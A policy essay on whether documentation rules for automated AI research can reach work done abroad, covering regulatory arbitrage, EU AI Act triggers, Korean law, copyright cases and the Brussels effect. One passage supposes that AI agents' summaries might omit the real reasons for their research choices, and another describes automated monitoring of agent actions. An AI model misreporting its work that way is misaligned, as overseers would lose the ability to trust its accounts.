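# Regulatory arbitrage and the international reach of one jurisdiction's documentation rules for AI research

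## Documentation rules, and why their reach is in question

The European Union's AI Act and California and New York state laws on large AI developers now require companies to document how they build advanced AI systems. The required documents differ, but all are meant to let someone outside the engineering team, usually a regulator, follow how the developer made a system and why it behaves as it does. A legal duty to keep or disclose such records is a legibility mandate.

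Each of these laws is also a unilateral mandate, because one jurisdiction made it without agreement from the other places where developers do or could do the regulated work. Dutch and EU rules apply to a chemical plant in Rotterdam because the plant stands there. An AI training experiment is harder to assign to one jurisdiction, because staff in one country can run it on computers in another, and the resulting model may never go on sale in either.

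### One experiment and its record

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher at an AI laboratory wants a model that makes fewer mistakes in long calculations. She gives the problem to a group of AI agents, models set up to write code, run it and act on the results over many steps. The agents propose forty changes to the training data, write the code for each, and test each in a small training run overnight. They discard thirty-eight, combine the other two, test the combination at a larger scale, and send her a page of results with a recommendation. She approves it, and the laboratory adds the combined change to the training plan for its next model.

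OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI to divide this kind of work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In the example, a human made the decisions at the start and end, and the agents did nearly everything in between. This is a modest instance of automated AI research, which means research and engineering on AI systems that AI systems largely carry out themselves.

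A law might require a record from which a person could reconstruct what the agents changed and why. Reconstructing what they changed is fairly easy, because code, data, settings and results already exist as files, and machines have become good at rerunning them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites CORE-Bench, a test that gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

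The hard part is establishing why the agents dropped those thirty-eight changes and whether they dropped any of them for a bad reason. A complete log of their steps could run to thousands of pages, and their one-page summary could omit the real reason for a choice. Someone has to turn the log into an account that a person can follow, and then check the account against the log.

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), existing laws require reports on models, general safety frameworks and periodic summaries of risk. A requirement to record every experiment would be more detailed and much stronger, but it shows most clearly where the burden of documentation comes from.

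### How much of the research AI systems already do

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines "leads" as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, which is the last step before full autonomy on a scale that starts at no AI involvement. Anthropic also said that AI either leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. The share that Claude leads rose steeply, from less than 1% in February according to Mint, or from 1% in March according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

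OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, and by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Running time is weak evidence of who did the thinking. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

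Both figures come from the laboratories themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most data on the subject comes from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. They propose tracking other measures, including the capital share of research spending and whether human oversight keeps pace.

The one outside assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Anthropic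 had not released the models behind the speed-up, so a law that applies only after a product is released would not yet have covered them.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the time, money and sometimes performance that a developer gives up to keep a record people can follow. The money goes on storage and on staff who write and check the records. Performance suffers if the developer has to give up a method that works because nobody can explain it, or has to make agents write their working notes in plain language when a denser form would work better. Time is probably the largest part of the tax, because people do not read faster when the agents work faster.

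Anthropic already shows a sign of this. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a June 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that human code review had become the constraint as Claude produced more code. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall speed.

A little arithmetic shows what that implies for a documentation rule. Let a research cycle contain *w* hours of work that agents can speed up by a factor *s*, and *h* hours of human reading and checking that they cannot. A developer that keeps the record needs *w/s + h* hours per cycle, and a developer that skips it needs *w/s*. The second developer is therefore faster by a factor of

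1 + *sh/w*.

If a cycle takes 90 hours of work and 10 hours of reading the record, a developer that skips the record completes 1.11 times as many cycles. If agents do the work ten times faster, but the record and the time needed to read it stay the same, the factor rises to 2.11. On these assumptions, the advantage of skipping the record grows as work is automated, which is when an intelligible record would be most useful.

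The assumptions favour a pessimistic conclusion. They include a human reading everything and no benefit to the developer from that reading, although a good record also helps engineers find bugs that would spoil the next run. A laboratory can also automate much of the checking. In Anthropic's safety monitoring, according to Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those a week reach a human. That system looks for dangerous behaviour and was not built to explain research, but it gives an idea of how small the human share of the checking could be. A mandate that accepted records written and checked by AI would cost far less than one that required human readers. People's ability to follow the research would then depend on how far they could trust the AI's account of it.

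Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the wider idea that removing safeguards gives a useful advantage. He argues that companies report that well-designed governance streamlines their development, and that clear rules keep uncertainty about liability from paralyzing them. He also points out that leads in AI do not last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

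The first argument relies on research about regulation and innovation, much of which concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges. A factory that filters its smoke does not have to wait for a person to read an account of each day's production before it starts the next. The argument about short leads is stronger, but it mostly concerns what a country gains by deregulating. A company whose rivals are only months behind can lose its place if documentation delays it by a few weeks, even if nobody gains a lasting lead from the race. So even if Abiri is right, companies can still have most of their incentive to avoid the tax.

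### Arbitrage, breach and relocation

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or in what form an activity takes place so that a lighter rule applies, while the activity stays much the same. A developer that wants to avoid the documentation burden might run the forty experiments through a subsidiary in a country with no documentation rule. Or, if the rule takes effect only when a model is sold, it might use the resulting model in-house and never sell it. The agents do the same work in either case, but regulators have no violation to punish. They would have one if the developer had stayed where the rule applies and kept no record. If the legislature dislikes the result, it has to rewrite the law.

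Ordinary relocation can look the same from outside as regulatory arbitrage. Laboratories put computers where electricity is cheap and open offices where engineers live. If a move would still make sense with the same documentation rules in both places, the lighter rule is a side effect. Decisions will often have mixed motives, and a company has little reason to disclose which one mattered. But the motive hardly affects the rule's reach, because a record that no law requires is optional whether the developer moved for cheap power or to escape the paperwork.

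OpenAI has published a small example of how readily research shifts when a restriction covers only part of it. On August 7, 2026, it imposed extra security restrictions on its own Astra model, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI was complying with an internal rule, so the shift was neither a breach nor arbitrage, and the substitute experiments may have differed a great deal from the ones they replaced. The economic incentive is the same under a jurisdiction's rules, because idle computing power is expensive and researchers will use it outside the restricted area.

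### Rules on products, processes and developers

How easily a developer can escape a documentation rule depends on the rule's jurisdictional trigger, which is the fact that makes the law apply. The trigger might be a sale in the territory, an office there, or the size of the company.

A rule on a product applies when someone offers the product. In the example, the laboratory would have to provide its documents when it released the new model, but not if it kept the model internal. Kwon and Casper trace much of current AI regulation to assumptions inherited from the regulation of ordinary goods, namely that development comes before deployment, that the risk comes from outside use, and that duties begin at market entry. The proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a particularly clear example because, on their reading, its enforcement provisions apply only to systems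 that a company releases externally.

A rule on a process applies to the work itself, so the forty training runs would need a record whatever became of the model. Pharmaceutical regulation similarly requires companies to submit trial protocols before and during testing, long before there is a drug to sell. A process rule covers unreleased models, but it makes geographic reach a more pressing question than a product rule does, because the work may happen abroad.

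An entity-based rule applies to a developer because of what the company is or what it spends. It can require records about both in-house and released systems. A company that moves one experiment abroad may still be covered, but the rule applies only if the company has some connection to the jurisdiction, and a developer with no presence there may have none.

Real statutes mix these types. For example, a law can be triggered by a sale but require documents about the training that preceded it. The duty arises only if the trigger is met, so the trigger is the part to look at first.

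| Law | Takes effect | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Placing a model on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Being a developer of frontier models, with heavier duties for large ones |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Being a large developer of frontier models, with a link to New York |

The EU uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many systems. Placing it on the market means making it available there for the first time. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois SB 315 is another state measure aimed at developers.

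### Reach, escape and checking

Whether any of these laws can secure a usable record of AI research depends on three questions, the first of which is whether the rule can reach work done abroad. A legislature can write a broad duty, but the duty binds no one unless the jurisdiction has a connection to the developer, the model or the work.

A developer may be able to avoid a documentation rule by moving the research, keeping the model for internal use, or staying out of the market concerned. But EU rules tend to spread abroad because companies follow them everywhere or other states copy them, which is known as the Brussels effect. Avoiding the rule may not be worthwhile if separate practices for separate markets cost more than one strict practice.

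*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that empirical information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows both what voluntary outside checks can achieve and their limits. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic had issued in August, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration then under way. METR's own full report ran to about a hundred pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

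Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. This is a serious problem for rules that require legible research records, because a record clear enough to explain an advance to a regulator may also be clear enough for a competitor to copy the advance. METR saw the evidence because Anthropic had invited it in. A foreign regulator without an invitation would need legal power to demand the records and a way to tell whether they were complete.

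## How a law reaches work done in another country

The AI Act's duties depend on things that happen inside the EU, because an EU official cannot walk into a laboratory in California and ask to see its research logs. Article 2(1) lists these things. Points (a) to (c) cover suppliers who bring AI to the EU market, users based in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. To see what a developer would have to change to avoid each point, suppose the laboratory with the forty overnight experiments employs its researchers in California and rents its computers in Texas.

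### Supplying the EU market

Point (a) applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or model and supply it under their own name. It covers them when they place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU, regardless of where they are based or where they trained the model. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that a first supply in the EU in the course of business counts as placing on the market even if it is free. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to point (a).

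The threshold for entering the EU market is low. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* summarises the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, under which a developer enters the market if it offers a model for download, through a cloud service, or through an interface that other companies' software can call. Building the model into a chatbot or app available in the EU also counts, as does supplying it to another company that does any of these things. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but only the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so developers have good reason to plan around the Commission's interpretation.

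Once the laboratory's new model is on sale in Europe, the same documentation rules apply whether its computers are in Texas or Brazil. The main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, is for the provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include, at a minimum, the key design choices and the reasons for them.

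The laboratory would probably have to explain the training data change it adopted. It might not have to mention the thirty-eight changes that the agents dropped, because the documentation describes the finished model. The overnight tests in the example also came before the large pre-training run, which is where the Commission starts a model's lifecycle.

To escape point (a), the laboratory has to keep the model off the EU market. It could use the model only in-house, although Pistillo argues that giving staff in an EU office access to an internal system can amount to putting it into service. It could also sell the model elsewhere and forbid its use in the EU. According to Arnold & Porter, that prohibition has to be clear and unequivocal, and a customer that ignores it takes over the provider's duties. Those duties include documenting the training, which the customer did not carry out and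 may know very little about.

### Users and outputs inside the EU

Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the EU. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If the laboratory opened a Paris office and researchers there directed the agents, it would become a deployer in the EU even though the agents still ran in Texas. Moving the computers again would not change that, so the laboratory would have to close the office or cut off the office's access to the agents.

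The laboratory might not bother, because deployers have little to document. According to the European Commission, deployers' main duties concern high-risk systems, which they must use as instructed, monitor, and place under competent human oversight. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment and law enforcement, but not AI research. A model's provider must document its training, so point (b) can bring the Paris researchers within the Act without producing any account of what their agents did.

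Point (c) of Article 2, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, presents this as a way to prevent companies from avoiding the law by having the work done abroad. Without the rule, for example, a European bank could hire a foreign firm to score its loan applicants and use the scores in Europe while the scoring system stayed outside the law. The recital limits the rule to output *intended* for use in the EU, which protects a foreign company whose results end up there by accident.

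On a plain reading, a page of experimental results sent to a colleague in Paris is output used in the EU. The laboratory can avoid this by not sending the page. The recital's reference to intention counts against a broader reading, under which Europeans who buy a model are in a sense using the output of the agents whose code changed its training data. That reading would also extend point (c) to almost every tool that contributed to anything sold in Europe. Even if a court accepted it, point (c) would not trigger the documentation duties in Article 53, because it mentions AI systems and not general-purpose models.

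Matheson's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* says the Act's territorial scope depends mainly on a system's effect on the EU, wherever the operator is located. That overstates the Act's reach over research records. Points (b) and (c) cover many parties but provide almost no information about how a system was made. Almost everything a European regulator could learn about foreign AI research through these three triggers comes from point (a).

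### The representative and the file

A regulator also needs someone in its jurisdiction to deal with. Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU. They must do so by written mandate before placing a model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*).

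The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation and the provider's contact details available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model enters the market (myctrl.tools, *Article 54.3(b)*). It must also answer reasoned requests for information and cooperate with the authorities. Friedl (2025) points out that this cooperation extends to action against other companies' products built on the model, such as a chatbot.

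If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This gives a law firm or small compliance company some leverage over a much larger client, although a representative that depends on the client's fees may be slow to use it. Providers of open-source models need a representative only if the model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most powerful models.

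So one copy of the file is in the EU, where a regulator can get it without help from an American court. But it is the same Annex XI file, with the same gaps. The agents' logs and the thirty-eight abandoned changes stay in Texas, and getting them would depend on the AI Office's separate powers to demand documents. Friedl mentions automatically generated logs among the things a representative may have to hand over, but those come from the rules on high-risk systems. They record how a system operates once in use, so they would not explain the research behind it.

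### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This test is wider than the EU's in one respect, because it does not depend on formally placing a product on the market. Moving research to another country does not avoid the law if the effect in Korea remains. A model that never leaves a foreign laboratory has no Korean users, and any effect on the Korean market would be remote.

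Korea requires fewer companies to appoint a representative than the EU does. The duty applies to foreign operators that have no address or office in the country and meet any one of three size thresholds. The government's decree sets these at 1 trillion won in total annual revenue (roughly $700 million), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, and an average of a million daily users in Korea.

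The representative's tasks differ too. It submits the results of safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and it applies for official confirmation of whether a system is "high-impact", Korea's rough equivalent of high-risk. It also helps keep records on high-impact systems accurate and current. None of these tasks is equivalent to keeping the EU's ten-year file on how a provider built its model. If the representative breaks the law in this role, the law treats the breach as the operator's own.

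South Korea's penalties are very small. Failing to appoint a representative carries a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large developer might comply with the Korean rule to stay on good terms with the government, but it would have little reason to rearrange its research to avoid such a small fine.

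### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright law is the clearest test so far of whether the location of AI training matters, because training requires copying works and the copying has to happen somewhere. EU law lets copyright owners opt out of having their works copied for commercial data mining. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including those opt-outs. Under Recital 106, any provider that places such a model on the EU market should comply with this requirement, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

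A developer could argue that EU copyright law does not govern copying in Texas, so a policy of complying with that law need not cover copying there. The legislature clearly wrote Recital 106 to block this argument. But a recital can only help a court interpret an article and cannot create a duty by itself, and it is uncertain how much weight a court would give this one.

English law had no comparable condition for entering the market when Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying Getty's images during training, but argued that none of the copying took place in the UK. UK copyright covers only acts committed there. Getty had grounds to suspect that some copying had happened in the UK, because some of the company's staff and contractors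 worked there. But Stability's witnesses said all the training had run on cloud servers elsewhere, and nobody had needed to download the datasets to a British computer. Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial in June 2025.

Mondaq attributes Getty's difficulty in proving where training happened partly to the complicated way Stability trained the model and partly to Stability's limited record-keeping, although Getty also failed to follow up some leads properly. A claimant who has to prove the location of training needs the kind of records a legibility mandate would require, and without that mandate, poor records help the defendant.

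In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), an order dated December 16, Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the training claim without ruling on its merits, so the order does not establish that training abroad is lawful. She had the order state that Getty pursued the claim until closing submissions and then abandoned it, so that nobody, in the UK or elsewhere, could later suggest that the court had decided it.

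Getty did pursue a second claim to judgment, and it is more relevant to work done abroad. UK law also prohibits importing or distributing an "infringing copy". According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. A rule of this kind applies the domestic standard to work done abroad if someone brings the result into the country, so moving the servers is no defence.

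Smith rejected this claim in November 2025 for a reason unrelated to geography. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* quotes her finding that the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". She read the statute to mean that something containing no copy cannot be an infringing copy. She gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and reasonable lawyers could disagree. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026), dated November 23, still referred to the appeal as current. The appeal does not include the abandoned training claim.

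An Indian court has been much less willing to treat server location as decisive. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi for training on its reports, and OpenAI objected that its servers were outside India. It cited the Getty case, though Smith had not ruled on the point. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court rejected the objection on July 24, 2026. The court called storage on American servers the "terminal link" in a chain that began with access to works from India and ended with answers for Indian users. It reasoned that if the place of storage decided the case, anyone could evade Indian copyright law by moving storage abroad.

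The court refused to issue an interim injunction against OpenAI and took the provisional view that Indian law permits storage for training, but the case continues. The court found jurisdiction partly because ANI has its offices in Delhi and ChatGPT was answering people in India. A laboratory that trained a model on Indian news but never offered it in India would have a better argument against jurisdiction than OpenAI had.

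### Whether such rules intrude on other states

Under Recital 106, an American company should respect European opt-outs even when it copies works in Texas, where American law might permit the copying despite an opt-out. The objection is that legislators in Brussels are deciding a question for people who cannot vote them out. This objection becomes stronger as more countries apply their rules abroad. A developer that sells in thirty countries could have to document one training run thirty times, and one country might demand details about data that another forbids the company to disclose. American officials have made a political version of the complaint. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised foreign governments for tightening rules on American technology companies.

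The usual reply is that the EU is only setting terms for entering its own market. States have long done this with ordinary goods. A foreign slaughterhouse exporting meat to Europe has to meet European hygiene standards, and inspectors check the slaughterhouse as well as the meat. European developers have the same duties, so the rule does not single out foreigners, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere. The legal scholar Joanne Scott (2014) calls this "territorial extension", meaning that something inside the territory triggers the law, which then takes account of conduct outside it.

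The EU's highest court accepted similar reasoning in 2011, in a case brought by American airlines. The EU had required airlines to surrender allowances for emissions from flights using its airports, including emissions over the Atlantic or the United States. The court upheld the scheme because the airlines had chosen to fly to and from European airports. But China told its airlines not to take part, the United States passed a law in 2012 allowing its government to forbid American airlines from doing so, and the EU cut the scheme back to flights within Europe. A documentation rule for AI could likewise survive a court challenge and still fail because other governments refuse to accept it.

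The market-entry reply works best when the foreign work went into the product on sale. Europeans who use a model have an obvious interest in how the developer trained it. They have less interest in an experiment that the developer abandoned, and very little in a separate model used only inside the company. The EU could still call documentation of all a developer's research worldwide a condition of selling a model in Europe, but by the same reasoning it could require the developer to give its staff in Texas European holidays. The weaker the connection between the record and the product, the more the rule looks like regulation of another country's laboratories. The reply also depends on the developer's choice to enter the market, so it doesn't justify binding a developer that stays out.

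### Which triggers survive a move

The table ranks the triggers by how easily a developer can defeat them by moving the research, starting with the easiest.

| Fact that makes the law apply | Where it appears | Effect of moving the research | What the developer has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work happens in the territory | Getty's abandoned training claim | Usually defeats the rule | The location of the computers, and sometimes of the staff |
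| Someone based in the territory uses the system | AI Act, Article 2(1)(b) | Defeats it only if the users move too | The location of the people with access |
| Output or effects reach the territory | AI Act, Article 2(1)(c); Korea's AI Basic Act | None, unless the results also stay abroad | Where the results go and whom they affect |
| The developer supplies the product there | AI Act, Article 2(1)(a), read with Recital 106 | None | Whether it sells there at all |

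The middle two rows could change places for some companies. A laboratory can keep research results abroad quite easily, and might find that less trouble than closing a Paris office whose staff it wants to retain. A company that sells finished analysis to European clients depends on delivering its output to them, but hardly needs an office there.

The EU gets nearly all its information about foreign research through the route in the bottom row, and developers cannot avoid it by moving their computers elsewhere. It does depend on the developer wanting European customers more than it minds keeping the record.

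## The Brussels effect applied to records of AI research

The Brussels effect would spread the Act's documentation practices beyond models sold in Europe. Either developers would keep European-style records for models and experiments the Act doesn't cover, because one routine is cheaper than two, or other governments would write the same duty into their own laws.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the effect, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its standards without help from international institutions or other states. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about her later book, she listed five conditions that must all hold. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, institutions able to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rule has to apply to an inelastic target, meaning one that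 cannot move away when the rule becomes a burden. Finally, companies have to prefer one standard everywhere to different practices for different markets. Bradford says this last condition, non-divisibility, is the most important in the theory.

### Market, institutions and strictness

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and Bradford thinks few global companies can afford to give them up. That gives the EU leverage over a developer's European revenue, but research is worth more to a developer than the European revenue it generates. If the forty overnight experiments in the earlier example improve the laboratory's next model, the laboratory gains in every country where it sells the model, and again when it uses the model for further research.

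The EU also has authorities to enforce the Act, including the AI Office, but they were still building up their capacity in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026). Research records are hard to police even for a well-staffed office. An official who reads that a developer changed its training data to reduce arithmetic errors has no simple test of whether that was the real reason, whereas a food inspector can send a sample of meat to be tested.

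The EU is stricter than California on some points and more lenient on others. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, compares California's SB 53 with the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The Code's shortest deadline for reporting an incident is two days. California allows 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Bradford says that the more stringent regulator prevails when her conditions hold, but here a developer that wants a single set of procedures has to combine the strictest parts of both sets of rules.

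### Research can move and customers cannot

Bradford limits her theory to regulatory targets that do not move to another jurisdiction. She says consumers cannot leave when regulation becomes cumbersome, whereas capital can. She uses this distinction to explain the difference between the EU, which regulated consumer markets and the environment, and the United States, which in recent decades mostly regulated finance.

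Much like capital, an AI experiment can move easily between countries. A laboratory can send forty training runs to computers abroad and have the results by morning. Moving the whole laboratory is slower, because it needs staff, electricity and chips. But the European customers for the finished model stay in Europe wherever the experiments ran. So a documentation rule triggered by the sale has an inelastic target, one that can't easily move away, even though the experiments it covers are mobile.

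The Brussels effect extends to research records only if the research leads to something Europeans buy, not if the laboratory keeps the model for further experiments. A rule triggered by the experiments themselves would have an elastic target, because developers could move them outside the EU and still serve their European customers.

Compliance can also reduce demand. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that if compliance makes a product worse or more expensive, buyers may turn away from it, and the shrinking market makes companies more willing to leave. This is a smaller problem for documentation rules than for most others, because a model works the same whether or not it is documented. It becomes serious if the developer has to give up a method that nobody can explain.

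### What a developer can split

Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons for following one standard everywhere. Companies cannot complete a global merger in only some countries, so the strictest authority's conditions affect the whole deal. Sometimes the technology makes it hard to separate one market's service from another's. In other cases a company could separate them, but it would lose the savings of producing a single version.

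The technical and economic reasons both apply strongly to a large AI model. The developer trains it once, sells the same model in many countries, and would not repeat an expensive training run just to have an undocumented version for the rest of the world. The technical file it writes for the EU therefore documents the model for every market.

The benefits of documentation rules spread abroad less easily than the record-keeping itself. If a toy manufacturer removes a dangerous chemical to satisfy European rules and uses the same recipe everywhere, a child in Brazil gets a safer toy. An AI model's technical file, however, does not come with the model. A Brazilian regulator has no right to see it unless Brazilian law provides one, so the developer can make one record and disclose it only in Europe.

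The Act could have some legal effect abroad, because a court or government elsewhere can more easily demand a file that already exists. The company can no longer object that writing one would be too much work. Its lawyers will know this, which gives them a reason to keep the file as short as the Act allows.

Developers can also split product features, for instance by showing a notice only to users in Europe. Research projects are even easier to split. Suppose a person needs ten hours to read and check an account of all forty changes, at fifteen minutes each. If the law requires an account only of the two changes that went into the European model, the work takes half an hour. In general, if the agents run *n* experiments, *k* of them end up in the product, and each takes *r* hours to explain and check, limiting the account to the product saves

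*r*(*n* − *k*)

hours. The developer will want to split its records whenever that saving exceeds the cost of sorting the experiments. Automation increases *n* much faster than *k*, because agents can try far more ideas than a model can use.

The sorting is cheap because the developer can let the agents log everything, wait for the results, and pay people to explain only the changes it adopts.

A much stricter rule could change this. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for cases where a company changes a fundamental feature early in development and then has to maintain two versions in parallel. Writing a file doesn't require a fork, but a ban on selling models whose developers cannot explain their main design choices might. The developer would then have to choose between training a second model for Europe and using explainable methods worldwide. If it chose the explainable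 methods, the rule would change research everywhere. But the rule would also impose the highest legibility tax, which would give the developer its strongest reason to leave the European market.

### What the early forecasts got right

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal and three months before ChatGPT's release. They tentatively expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act. They estimated high-risk systems at 5–15% of the EU's AI market and listed record-keeping among the duties for those systems that were most likely to spread through companies' own choices.

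That prediction remains largely untested. In the draft Act, record-keeping mainly meant logs of a high-risk system's operation, which would contain little about the research behind it. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The forecast was more accurate about general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal did not class them as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung warned that legislators might add requirements for them, and the legislators did. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a worldwide effect was likely for some of these models, depending partly on whether compliance required changes as early as pre-training. The documentation duty requires no such change, so developers have less reason to adopt a single worldwide practice.

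They probably underestimated the effect of transparency rules. They expected a very weak effect from the rule that people should know when they are dealing with an AI, because a company could add a notice for Europeans alone. The final Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Since that duty took effect on August 2, 2026, Anthropic has added an invisible watermark to Claude's text and signed origin data to its images, and The Next Web reports that it does so for users worldwide. One likely reason is that text written for a customer in Texas can quickly reach a reader in Paris.

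This is the clearest evidence that the Act has changed a major developer's conduct outside Europe. But OpenAI joined an industry standard for watermarks in May 2026, before the duty applied, so European law is not the only reason developers use them. Watermarks are also easier to verify than research records. Anthropic has promised to publish documentation on how outsiders can detect its watermarks, whereas an experiment that a laboratory abandoned and never wrote up leaves no trace in the product.

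Alex Engler argued for a smaller effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written before the Act was final. He accepted that manufacturers of physical products would often follow the European rules everywhere, because two production lines cost more than one, but software is more flexible. A company that builds hiring software makes different models for different jobs and countries, and Engler expected it to apply the full European rules only to the models used in Europe. It might keep logs everywhere, since a logging tool is easy to reuse, but it would be less likely to pay for human oversight or careful testing where no regulator would check.

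Engler's counterexample was LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one connected network of users and are hard to separate by country. A large general-purpose model is similar because customers everywhere share it, but the experiments behind the model are more like the hiring software. Engler was writing about products and did not discuss research. Applying his distinction between cheap logs and expensive human work to the forty-experiment example, the agents' logs would exist for all the experiments, and the human explanation only for the few that a law covered.

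Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that the Act will probably spread, but warn that countries copying it would import a weakness in how it protects rights. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the internal market and modelled it on product-safety law. The Act's duties therefore treat an AI system as a discrete product, and providers of high-risk systems usually check their own compliance. Almada and Radu argue that this approach gives weak protection to some of the rights the EU says it wants to promote.

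Almada and Radu's argument is about rights, but it applies equally to research records. A country that copied the Act's documentation duties would, like the EU, get a file about a finished model that leaves out the abandoned experiments. A weak rule may still be better than none, so copying the Act does damage mainly where it displaces something stronger. Almada and Radu think this could happen at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. They say the EU used negotiations there to shape a proposed AI convention along the lines of its own Act.

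### Companies that cite the Act

A 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies worldwide has revived claims of a Brussels effect in AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% referred to the Act, and 47% of the companies that referred to it had their headquarters outside the EU.

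Multiplying the percentages gives about 386 companies with a framework. About 205 of them cited the Act, and about 96 of those, roughly 3% of the sample, were outside the EU. About 34 of the 96 (35%) were American. The foundation says the effect is "not yet broad-based", though it considers it visible and significant.

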